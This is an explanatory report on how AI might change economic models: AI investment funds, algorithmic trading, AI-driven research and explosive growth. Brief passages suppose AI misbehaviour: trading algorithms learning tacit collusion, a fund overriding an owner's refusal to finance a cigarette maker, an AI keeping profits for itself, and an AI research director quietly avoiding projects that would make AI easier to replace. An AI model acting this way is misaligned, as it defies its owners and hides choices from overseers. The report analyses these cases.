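One can defend the fund, because people often save less than they later wish they had, and an owner's impatience may be a mistake that a good adviser would correct. In the earlier business cycle example, where the household saved too little, extra saving counted as an improvement. Whether the 3 points harm or help the owner depends on which discount rate reflects the owner's real interests, and the model includes only one discount rate.

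### Sending capital where it earns most

An AI fund could also leave total saving unchanged and choose better companies. In an efficient economy, investors move capital until an extra unit adds the same output everywhere. In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow compared how much output extra capital and labor would add at different factories, treated the gaps as wedges, and calculated how much more the same inputs could produce if the gaps were smaller. They estimated that reducing the gaps to the US level would raise manufacturing TFP by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Later work by Klenow and others found that measurement errors account for part of the gaps.

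In the two-firm economy from the first section, an extra unit of capital would add 0.11 units of output at the firm with 200 units of capital and 0.17 at the firm with 100. An economist can infer from this gap that capital is in the wrong place. An AI that moved 50 units from the first firm to the second would raise TFP by 1.4 percent, and output by 2.4 percent in the long run, after households add more capital. As with AI managers, this is a one-time increase in output that does not raise its long-run growth rate.

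The figure of 1.4 percent omits much that matters to an owner. The smaller firm may earn more per unit of capital because it is riskier. Moving money there would raise average output, but the owner might prefer the safer mix. Or the smaller firm may make cigarettes, and the owner may refuse to finance it. An AI that ignored the refusal would raise measured TFP, because the method treats any failure to put capital where its return is highest as misallocation, even when the owner has a moral reason for it.

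The TFP figure also doesn't show who gains. If the company that supplies the AI charges 1.4 units a year for its services, output still rises by 1.4 units, but savers receive none of the increase.

### Mistakes that every fund shares

Poor decisions by individual funds do little damage when their errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 small AI funds invest the 300 units of capital, and each wrongly gives two-thirds of its money to one of the two firms. If each fund picks that firm at random, the firms end up with about 150 units each, give or take 2, and output is almost exactly 100. If all the funds run on one AI system and favor the same firm, that firm gets 200 units and output falls to 98.6.

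Hadfield and Koh's argument about AI shoppers rests on this logic. They describe two harms. The first is that people get a worse selection than they would have chosen, even if prices don't change. The second occurs when the AI's mistakes lean in one direction, which can happen if it favors certain marketplaces or outsiders manipulate it. Prices then stop reflecting what people want, which affects everyone, including those who don't use AI. Extending their argument to investment adds a third harm, because a company with an overpriced stock can raise money too cheaply and grow too large.

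Even partly shared mistakes are hard to average away. If each fund typically misjudges a company's value by 10 percent and the errors are independent, the average error of 1,000 funds is about 0.3 percent. If the correlation between any two funds' errors is 0.25, the average error stays at about 5 percent even if more funds are added. Funds that use different AI systems could still have correlated errors if developers trained the systems on similar data.

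Investors who notice an overpriced stock can profit by selling it, which pushes its price back toward its real value. Such trades would correct most shared mistakes if enough money remained outside the common system and the mistakes became visible within a few months. They would be much less effective at correcting mistakes about the value of a factory that will not make a profit for ten years.

Skilled AI traders can also distort prices. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which AI speculators have inside knowledge of an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade. The algorithms earned more than they would have by competing with each other, even though they did not communicate, agree or intend to collude.

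Traders can earn more if they all hold back than if they compete. For example, two traders know that a company's shares, priced at $100, are worth $110, and every share they buy raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys 333 shares, the price rises to $106.67 and each makes $1,111. If both hold back and buy 250, the price rises only to $105 and each makes $1,250. The price then reflects half of what they know instead of two-thirds, so investors who rely on it misjudge the company's value by more.

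Dou and colleagues found two ways algorithms learn this restraint. When there is little random trading and many investors pay little attention to information, the algorithms learn price triggers, trading aggressively to punish a rival when the price suggests that the rival has bought too much. In other conditions, they discard aggressive strategies too early because a few attempts happened to lose money, much as the pricing algorithms in shops may do. These results come from simulations, and real markets contain far more competitors with different methods. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the second mechanism depends on algorithms sharing the same learning biases, so the variety of systems in use again matters.

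It will take a long time to learn from real portfolios whether AI invests better than people. Suppose an AI fund's true average return is 2 percentage points a year above the market's, but its result in any one year typically differs from that average by 10 points. It would take almost a century of results for the fund's advantage to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Good results in 2025 and 2026, or a few bad months, are therefore very weak evidence about an AI fund's skill.

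### Whether an AI investor has a fixed objective

The 3-point wedge in the saving example works because the fund's discount rate is always 1 percent. A similar calculation applies to risk. In the standard formula for dividing money between stocks and safe bonds, the share in stocks equals their extra return over bonds divided by the product of risk aversion and variance. If that extra return is 6 points and stock returns have a standard deviation of 20 points a year, an owner with a risk aversion of 3 puts half the money in stocks.

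An AI fund with a risk aversion of 1.5 would put the whole portfolio in stocks. The average return would rise by 3 percentage points, but an owner with a risk aversion of 3 would consider this no better than holding only safe bonds. An economist could represent this fund exactly by using 1.5 for the portfolio choice and 3 for the owner's welfare. The economist would have to know the fund's risk aversion and be confident that it will not change.

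Some evidence suggests that language models have orderly preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which models behaved as if they were maximizing a consistent objective. Economist Writing Every Day, an economics blog, describes a 2026 experiment by Buchanan and Foster in which all six models tested demanded a higher expected return for taking more risk. Textbook investors do the same, and the portfolio formula requires at least this behavior.

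Orderly preferences can still differ between AI systems. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models risky choices, either with explicit odds or with a history of past outcomes, and found that models built for step-by-step reasoning chose differently from conversational ones. An investment company that replaced one kind with the other could therefore change its clients' exposure to risk without anyone deciding to. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger and more advanced models make more human-like choices in tasks that involve preferences. If so, owners who delegate to AI to avoid human quirks may get more of them as models improve.

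A single AI system's preferences can also shift. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimates language models' preferences from their choices in games about dividing money and in a simulated job search. Most models favored equal splits, more strongly than people usually do in experiments. Hiding the social setting in the prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals moved them toward maximizing their own payoff. Their preferences were less stable in the job search than in the one-time games. Investing for retirement is much more like the job search, since both involve a sequence of decisions.

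Developers may be able to set an AI model's attitude to risk in advance. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of doing this and found that further training was more stable and effective than instructions or examples in the prompt. But it found that some types of model, including those trained on human feedback, fit standard descriptions of risk preferences less well. An owner would still want to check the result. One method, from *Alignment Revisited* (2025), is to ask a model for its guiding principle, for example on investment risk, and then test whether its choices in specific situations follow that principle.

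Hadfield and Koh doubt that findings about current models will apply to their successors. They cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who question whether language models have stable preferences or can be reliably steered. Unstable preferences would be a more serious problem for a macroeconomist than a large wedge. If the fund's implied discount rate is 1 percent under one prompt and 6 percent under another, it aims for a capital stock of 5.6 years of output under the first and 3.0 under the second. No single value of τ describes that fund, and an average of the two would predict a capital stock it never aims for.

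Even a known and stable wedge can represent an AI-run fund only if the fund's profits go to its owner. If the AI kept some of the profits for its own purposes, the model would need a separate budget constraint for the AI.

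## AI as researcher: how growth models produce new ideas

If AI runs firms or invests savings better than people do, output rises once, and growth then returns to its old rate. For growth to last, technology (A) has to keep improving. In endogenous growth models, this improvement comes from research, so AI that does research can change the growth rate.

### From researchers to ideas

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, firms pay for research because a patent lets them sell the resulting product for more than it costs to make. As in the core model, any number of people can use one idea at the same time. If a chemist finds a better recipe for batteries, every battery factory can use it, though each still needs its own mixing equipment. A single discovery can therefore raise productivity across a whole economy.

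Romer assumed that each researcher adds the same percentage to technology however advanced it already is. Doubling the number of researchers would then permanently double the growth rate. Jones objected in 1995 that the number of US scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, while productivity growth had not risen. His alternative lets ideas become harder to find:

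dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

This is the ideas production function. The left side is the amount of new technology per year, and R is research input, such as the number of researchers. If λ is one, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas become harder to find and is unrelated to the household's β in the business cycle model. In Romer's version, β is zero. The equation leaves out a constant for research efficiency, which does not affect long-run growth.

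Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = R^λ / A^β

As technology advances, the denominator rises, so growth slows unless research input rises too. Growth stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth of A = λ × (growth of R) / β

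In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Jones, published an estimate of 3.1 for β in the whole US economy, with λ set to one. At that value, when technology doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 8.6 times as much research. If research input grows 4 percent a year, technology grows about 1.3 percent a year.

The long-run growth rate now depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, so a one-time increase in their number doesn't raise it permanently. Since the share of people doing research can't rise forever, long-run growth depends on population growth. If the number of researchers stopped growing, growth of 1.3 percent would fall by half within 25 years and keep falling. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, find the same pattern in a model where households save a fixed share of output and a fixed share of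 workers does research. More saving or more efficient research raises the level of technology, but population growth determines its long-run growth rate.

Le Van and colleagues also show that growth may not settle at a steady rate. In their model, knowledge becomes obsolete, and existing knowledge can make new discoveries much harder. When the stock of knowledge rises above its trend, research may fail to replace what goes out of date. The stock then falls, discoveries become easier, and the stock rises above its trend again. They present the parameter values behind these cycles as a theoretical stress test, so the result is a reason not to assume steady growth rather than a forecast.

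### What happens if research input grows 25 percent a year

It takes decades to raise and train a scientist, but a company can add AI researchers as fast as it can buy and power the computers to run them. Because computing power can be accumulated, AI could let R grow faster than the population. If R grew 25 percent a year and β stayed at 3.1, technology would eventually grow about 8 percent a year.

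Growth would take time to reach that rate. The middle column below starts from growth of 1.3 percent and applies the ideas production function year by year. The last column adds a weak link by assuming that AI can do unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up 90 percent of research work, while people do the rest.

| Years after research input speeds up | Growth of technology, no weak link | Growth of technology, people still do 10 percent of the work |
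|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 1.5% |

With an elasticity of 0.5 between research tasks, unlimited AI work on 90 percent of them raises research input to ten times its level without AI. If research input grows at 25 percent a year, it reaches that limit after 11 years, then returns to its old growth rate of 4 percent because only the human part can still grow. Technology ends up 2.1 times as advanced as it would have been without AI, but its growth rate returns to 1.3 percent. If the researchers whom AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the limit would be a hundredfold increase in research input, and technology would end up 4.4 times as advanced. In practice, growth would probably slow gradually as research input approached the limit.

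Jones says people still have to do some tasks, including deciding which hypothesis to test. Physical experiments are another possible weak link, because a clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many AI systems analyze it.

Duplication could lower the figure of 8 percent too. If λ were 0.5 for AI researchers and β stayed at 3.1, the same growth in research input would produce 4 percent instead. The historical data mainly determine the ratio of λ to β, so a low λ matters here only if AI researchers duplicate each other's work more than people do. Copies of one AI model might do so, for the same reason that copies of one AI manager make the same mistakes.

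Computers already contribute to research without replacing researchers. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, give capital its own exponent in the ideas production function. If κ is the exponent on research capital, γ the exponent on researchers and n population growth, their long-run result is

growth of A = n (κ + γ) / (β − κ)

Capital has a larger effect than its exponent, κ, suggests, because better technology raises output, which pays for more research equipment, which improves technology again. With their illustrative values of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 and population growth of 1 percent, doubling κ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises technology growth from 1.25 to 2 percent a year. The formula holds only while κ is smaller than β, and above that point the feedback becomes explosive.

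Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the importance of capital in research using 151 AI models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer vision tasks. They concluded that research with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, is about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research in general. If all research were this capital-intensive, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years. Two tasks in one field are a narrow basis for a claim about all research, and the size of the effect depends on β. With β at 3.1, doubling κ in the example would raise growth by only about a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.21 percent.

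### AI as a tool and AI as a researcher

AI can enter research input in two ways. As a tool, it makes each human researcher more productive. As a researcher, it adds to their number. If H is the number of human researchers, N the number of AI researchers and q the contribution of AI relative to one person, then

Tool: R = (1 + q) H

Researcher: R = H + qN

Suppose 100 scientists get a tool that raises their output by half. Research input jumps from 100 to 150, and technology growth rises from 1.3 to 1.9 percent a year. But the number of scientists still grows 4 percent a year, so technology growth gradually returns to 1.3 percent. Technology ends up 14 percent more advanced than it would have been without the tool.

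Now suppose the 100 scientists instead get one AI colleague as good as one of them, and the number of such colleagues grows 25 percent a year. At first this helps less than the tool, because research input is only 101 and grows 4.2 percent a year. After 20 years there are 219 scientists and 87 AI researchers, and research input grows 10 percent a year. After 30 years there are 324 scientists and 808 AI researchers, and research input grows 19 percent a year. A small but growing number of AI researchers therefore eventually raises research input more than a large one-time improvement in tools.

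*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), written for the research organization RAND, compares two futures. In Tool World, AI raises human researchers' productivity by 10 to 90 percent but never works alone. In Agent World, an AI agent can fully replace a person, and each agent does the work of 1 to 10 ordinary workers or 1 to 20 researchers. The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing power. That stock grows because the economy spends 0.3 to 10 percent of its output on computing power, while the price falls 15 percent a year. If output grows 2 percent a year and the share spent stays the same, purchases of computing power rise 20 percent a year. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help create more agents as computing gets cheaper.

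Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges each time.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth of GDP per year, mean of simulations | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Average growth of GDP per year, median simulation | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| GDP in 2045 compared with no AI, mean | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The average gap in annual growth between the two worlds is 3.8 percentage points. The median gap is 2.6 points, because a few simulations with extremely fast growth pull up the average. In about 2 percent of simulations, those with little computing power and inefficient agents, Tool World grows slightly faster.

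The gap includes more than the effect of AI research, because agents in Agent World also work in factories and offices and would raise output even if none of them discovered anything. The model also assumes that people and agents can fully replace each other, so there are no weak links. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if people and AI were complements.

The computing power needed to run one agent explains more of the variation in the gap than anything else. The share of output spent on computing power and the productivity of AI researchers also matter a great deal. This ranking partly reflects how much Sytsma let each value vary, with the computing power needed per agent ranging over a factor of 1,000. Sytsma classifies all three values as weakly grounded or highly speculative.

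By contrast, Sytsma hardly varies the difficulty of finding ideas, although the results are very sensitive to it. The description of this exponent is ambiguous, but in the notation used here it corresponds to a β of about 0.45 or 0.55, far below the economy-wide estimate of 3.1. If research input grew 20 percent a year from 2025, starting from productivity growth of 0.9 percent, technology in 2045 would be growing about 22 percent a year with a β of 0.5 and 6 percent with a β of 3.1. Sytsma lets AI researchers change the exponent by at most 0.03, and finds that a change of 0.01 can move the gap by one to three percentage points. With a β of 3.1, the advantage of Agent World would be considerably smaller.

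Agent World grows fastest in simulations where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers. Different passages of the RAND study put the growth advantage of these simulations over Tool World in 2045 at more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year. Simulations where agents are less than a quarter of researchers show only small gains, so Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture little of the benefit. But the share of AI researchers depends on other conditions in the model. It is high when computing power is plentiful and agents are efficient, and both also raise growth in other ways. The simulations therefore do not show what would happen if a government held the share at 50 percent while everything else stayed the same.

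Agent World also assumes that developers have solved alignment, meaning that the agents reliably serve human purposes. Sytsma chose this assumption to estimate the largest possible economic benefit, and calculated how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to justify forgoing that benefit. Through 2045, it would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma describes even the lower amount as a low bar if the alternative could include human extinction. Sytsma also acknowledges that counting all output as a benefit to people may be wrong if agents develop interests of their own or keep the returns from their work. In this report's terms, all the agents in the model are either tools or perfect delegates.

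### Solving a problem and choosing one

The ideas production function combines all research effort into one quantity, R, whatever the researchers work on. A researcher's choice of problem can matter more than the hours spent on it. Suppose a laboratory can run only one of ten projects, and one would produce 10 units of new technology while the other nine would produce 1 unit each. A director who picked at random would get 1.9 units on average, and a director who recognized the best project would get 10. The laboratory uses the same staff and equipment in both cases, so an economist could represent the difference only by changing the constant for research efficiency.

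AI has improved very quickly at solving problems that people give it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, point to how quickly it now solves very difficult open problems in mathematics.

In the growth model, this is a large increase in R. But before the AI began, mathematicians had decided which questions were worth asking. The solutions show that AI can do very difficult research, and they are much weaker evidence about whether it could have posed the problems.

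Researchers have begun to test this other ability, which they often call research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs.

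The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

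With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. One commenter on the forum LessWrong also objected that *TASTE* gave neither the human judges nor the models enough resources to form a considered opinion. More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with experts rather than whether the research would have succeeded, so an AI with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

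*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing AI proposals with later research. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers published in 2026. The models found many of the tasks and methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the specific approaches. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests these were weak ideas rather than good ones that people had missed.

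Two other tests found that models design studies well once they have a question. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model designs experiments better than human experts when the problem is fixed. Hall and Myers found that new models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* found seemingly the opposite, that models were better at finding directions than approaches, but it counted a direction as found if it matched what people were already working on, which is easier than finding a better question than an expert did. Its models also had to come up with both the question and the approach themselves.

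Research also requires other kinds of judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. Staff graded the results by hand, and no model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious flaw in an AI that decided which research to continue. The test covers one organization's work, judged by its own standard, but it is closer to ordinary research than a mathematics problem with a definite answer.

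This pattern fits the explanation in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post about AI safety research. AI can take over tasks with a score that anyone can check, such as making a model harder to trick into harmful behavior, but people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. AI could therefore make research much faster in fields with clear measures of success and help less in fields without them, a difference that a single R for the whole economy would not show.

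### Measuring how much research AI does

AI companies are the best place to look for growth in research input, because they use their own systems to develop the next ones. According to frmsaul, they are automating more and more of the development tasks that have a checkable score.

AI's share of research tasks differs from its share of research output, however. Suppose AI did a fixed quarter of research tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, research input would rise by 33 percent, or by 78 percent if the researchers it replaced did the remaining tasks equally well. The actual gain could be smaller, because AI work still costs money and supervision takes time. Some of AI's work may also be minor experiments or other tasks that nobody would have done without it.

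METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR has found that this horizon doubles in less than a year on mostly software tasks. Hall and Myers also cite analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025.

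These trends are strong evidence that AI can do a quickly growing range of research tasks, but economists cannot convert them directly into R. A model with a 20-hour horizon is not equivalent to 20 models with a one-hour horizon, because some projects need one mind to follow an idea for days. Doubling the horizon may also automate many tasks or very few, depending on how long the remaining tasks take. METR measures tasks whose answers it can check, which is the part of research where AI is strongest.

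Even a clear rise in the growth rate of technology would not show whether the faster growth will last. In the earlier table, growth was the same with and without the weak link for the first ten years.

### Who decides what research is for

Growth models describe some decisions about research. In Romer's model, people choose between research and ordinary work by comparing wages, and firms compare the cost of a discovery with the profits it will bring. An AI could make these choices without any change to the equations if it pursued the same profits. The models predict how much research an economy does, and they are a good guide to what happens when computers do more of it.

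The basic models cannot describe a change in what researchers study, because they represent technology as a single number, A. Suppose an economy divides its research equally between medicine and computing, and then an AI system takes over the decision and moves most of it to computing. If R is unchanged, A follows the same path as before, although people would have fewer cures and cheaper computers. Models of directed technical change, which Daron Acemoglu developed around 2000, partly solve this problem by including several kinds of technology and having researchers pursue the most profitable one. If one kind makes labor more productive and the other makes machines more productive, such a model can explain why research might favor machines.

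These models still assume that whoever chooses what to research seeks the greatest profit. To represent a research director with other aims, an economist would have to add a wedge between the most profitable field and the chosen one. This would be harder than adding a wedge to a saving decision, because a fund's discount rate affects the return on capital, which economists can measure, while nobody can measure the return on research that was never done. If an AI director passed over a promising project because the result would have made AI systems easier to replace, the project would be missing from the data, and the economist would probably conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

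## Models of explosive growth: what they change and what they keep

As long as some part of research still needs people, AI researchers speed up growth only for a while. Models of explosive growth describe economies in which AI can do enough of the work that human labor no longer limits growth. In some of these models, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

### One equation with three outcomes

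The simplest model follows a single technology, such as the software that runs AI. If S is the quality of the software, then, leaving out a constant for speed,

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

This is the ideas production function without the term for research input, so software grows at the rate S^(−β). Here β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves, net of any help that better software gives to research. If β is positive, growth slows as software improves. If β is zero, the growth rate is constant. If β is negative, growth speeds up, and S reaches infinity at a finite date.

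The table starts from S = 1 and growth of 2 percent a year.

| Years | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | S = 2.3, growing 1.3% a year | S = 2.7, growing 2% | S = 4, growing 4% |
| 90 | S = 3.6, growing 1.1% | S = 6.0, growing 2% | S = 100, growing 20% |
| 99 | S = 4.0, growing 1.0% | S = 7.2, growing 2% | S = 10,000, growing 200% |
| 100 | S = 4.0, growing 1.0% | S = 7.4, growing 2% | Infinite |

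The time until the explosion is one divided by the product of the initial growth rate and the size of β, which here is 1/(0.02 × 0.5), or 100 years. If growth started at 10 percent, it would be 20 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date is only a limit on how long the equation can hold. The last column also looks fairly ordinary for half a century, so growth data would give little early warning.

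A negative β may seem impossible, since ideas have been getting harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how it could happen. If AI does the research, the amount of research equals the number of computers times the efficiency of the software they run. Better software therefore adds researchers even when the number of computers stays the same. With λ as the exponent on research input, the equation becomes

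dS/dt = S^(1+λ−β)

In this version, β measures only the difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, software improves as if the net β were −0.2, and growth explodes even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

This model counts only improvements that make AI cheaper to run. Its paper calls the result a lower bound, because researchers could also make AI more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the usual models miss this distinction because they measure all research in one unit of efficiency. If an AI system can't design a good experiment, halving the cost of running it won't give it that ability, but a more capable system could take over the task. The paper therefore models AI research as a set of tasks that AI takes over in stages.

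### Labor that an economy can buy

Explosive growth in a whole economy requires increasing returns, which means that 1 percent more of every input that output can buy raises output by more than 1 percent. Today, output can buy machines and research but not more people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that this was less true in the distant past, when more food led to more people, who had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer used this feedback to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. The feedback ended when people in richer countries began having fewer children.

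AI that could replace workers would restore the feedback, because an economy could buy more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for explosive growth, which in the notation used here is

α + λ/β > 1

The exponent α applies to everything the economy can buy more of, which today means capital. If output rises by 1 percent and the economy invests a constant share of output, the extra capital eventually raises output by α percent. The extra research raises technology, and therefore output, by λ/β percent. If these two effects add up to more than 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the last.

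Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1, so λ/β is about 0.32 if λ is one. With α at one-third, α + λ/β is 0.65 today, so growth needs a rising population. If AI could do all the work that people do, α would be about 1 and the total would be 1.32. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an α of 0.68 is enough to push the total above one, so the conclusion holds even if some inputs, such as land, remain fixed.

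Growth can become very fast even without new technology. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines can replace people completely, and output is

Y = AK + BL

A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is the output of one worker. Once machines do nearly all the work, the economy grows at sA − δ a year. With the example economy's saving rate (s) of 21 percent and depreciation rate (δ) of 5 percent, growth is 2 percent a year if A is one-third, 16 percent if A is 1, and 37 percent if A is 2. Unlike in the core model, growth continues even when A stays constant, because an extra machine no longer needs an extra worker. If research also raises A, the growth rate keeps rising.

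Robots could become profitable without getting any better, because the cost below which they are worth building rises as capital accumulates and wages rise. Trammell and Korinek calculate that robots are worth building once capital per worker exceeds the cost of a robot times α/(1−α), which is half the robot's cost when α is one-third. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. By this formula, a robot that could do everything a worker does would already be worth building at any cost below about $850,000.

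Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. They also built a model in which digital workers accumulate like machines and technology stays constant. Growth passes 30 percent a year if

cost of one digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate that a digital worker costs about $15,000 by dividing the computing power of a human brain by the computing power that hardware delivers per dollar. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, which Western countries have often reached. But the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain. If a digital worker cost $50,000, the economy would have to save 46 percent of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to save all of it.

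### Research that pays for itself

AI might automate research long before it automates construction or nursing. Using the economy-wide estimate of λ/β, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone raises long-run growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate, which is not explosive.

They also give reasons why λ/β might be higher for AI researchers. One study they cite estimates that the ratio would be 0.6 if the average ability of researchers had not fallen as research expanded. Companies could avoid that fall by running copies of their best model. The ratio is also much higher than average in some fields. It is about 5 in computer chips if the industry learned nothing from other industries, and it appears to be above 1 in software.

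There could also be very many AI researchers. If software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these differences between fields in one model. AI can help with four activities: producing goods, improving software, improving hardware, and general research that raises the productivity of the rest of the economy. Better software and hardware make every dollar spent on computing go further. Higher output pays for more computing, and the computing goes back into all four activities. Growth is explosive if

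f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α) β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of work AI does in one activity: goods (Y), software (S), hardware (H) or general research (A). Each β measures how fast ideas become harder to find in one field.

The condition adds up the effects of a 1 percent rise in effective computing power, which is the number of chips times the quality of the hardware and software. If AI does half of software research, research input rises by 0.5 percent, and software eventually improves by 0.5/β_S percent. The same reasoning applies to hardware. In goods production, output rises by f_Y percent directly. General research raises technology by f_A/β_A percent, and dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra capital that better technology brings, as in the business cycle model. Better software, better hardware and higher output each increase effective computing power. If these increases total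 more than the original 1 percent, the next round is larger.

Davidson and colleagues use values of 1 for β_S, 0.2 for β_H and 3.1 for β_A. With α at one-third, the contributions are:

| Activity | Contribution if AI did all of the work |
|---|---|
| Producing goods | 1.00 |
| Software research | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5.00 |
| General research | 0.48 |
| Total | 7.48 |

Growth becomes explosive when the total exceeds 1. If AI does the same share of the work in all four activities, this happens once that share passes 1/7.48, or 13 percent. If AI works only on software and hardware, the threshold is 1/6, or 17 percent. If AI does all software research and nothing else, the total is exactly 1, the borderline between steady and explosive growth. In that case, having AI do any of the work in another activity would make growth explosive, and a β_S slightly above 1 would keep growth from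 being explosive.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other activities. The model reaches infinite output within six years. By the condition above, the total is 1.32, including 1 from software and 0.25 from hardware.

The result is sensitive to β_S, the value for software, because AI does all of the work on software. If β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and growth would not explode. The 13 percent threshold depends more on β_H, the value for hardware, which provides two-thirds of the total. That value comes from the rapid progress of computer chips, which may also have benefited from discoveries in chemistry, optics and other fields. If β_H were 1, the threshold would be 29 percent.

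### Weak links in the feedback loop

The condition treats each f as a constant, which is right if the elasticity of substitution between AI's tasks and people's tasks is one. If the elasticity is below one, as with weak links, AI's contribution shrinks as computing becomes plentiful. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and AI at first does half of the tasks in every activity and contributes as much as people do. One percent more computing then raises output in each activity by 0.5 percent, far above the threshold of 0.13 percent. If computing power grows tenfold but AI still does the same half of the tasks, one percent more computing raises output by only 0.09 percent, and the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

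The feedback can continue if AI takes over more tasks in the meantime:

| Effective computing power | Share of tasks AI must do to stay above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Starting level | 28% |
| 10 times as much | 55% |
| 100 times as much | 80% |
| 1,000 times as much | 93% |

This is why Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. In the table, "fast enough" means that people's remaining share of tasks falls by more than half with each tenfold increase beyond the first, so a few tasks that AI cannot learn would eventually stop the process.

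*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives explosive growth from another pair of inputs, data and capital. In its model, production generates data that AI uses to learn new tasks. Growth stays finite with data alone, because each additional piece adds less to what AI can learn, and with capital alone, because capital has diminishing returns. Together they give infinite output at a finite date, because more capital produces more data and more automation makes capital more useful.

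### GATE, which starts from computing power

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes the engineering of AI in more detail. It models how an economy spends money on chips, uses the chips to build AI systems, and uses those systems to do work.

In this model, better hardware or software gets more out of each dollar spent on computing. Hardware improvements apply only to chips bought afterward, while software improvements also apply to chips already installed. Each kind of efficiency follows an ideas production function like the ones above, with its own values for λ and β. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

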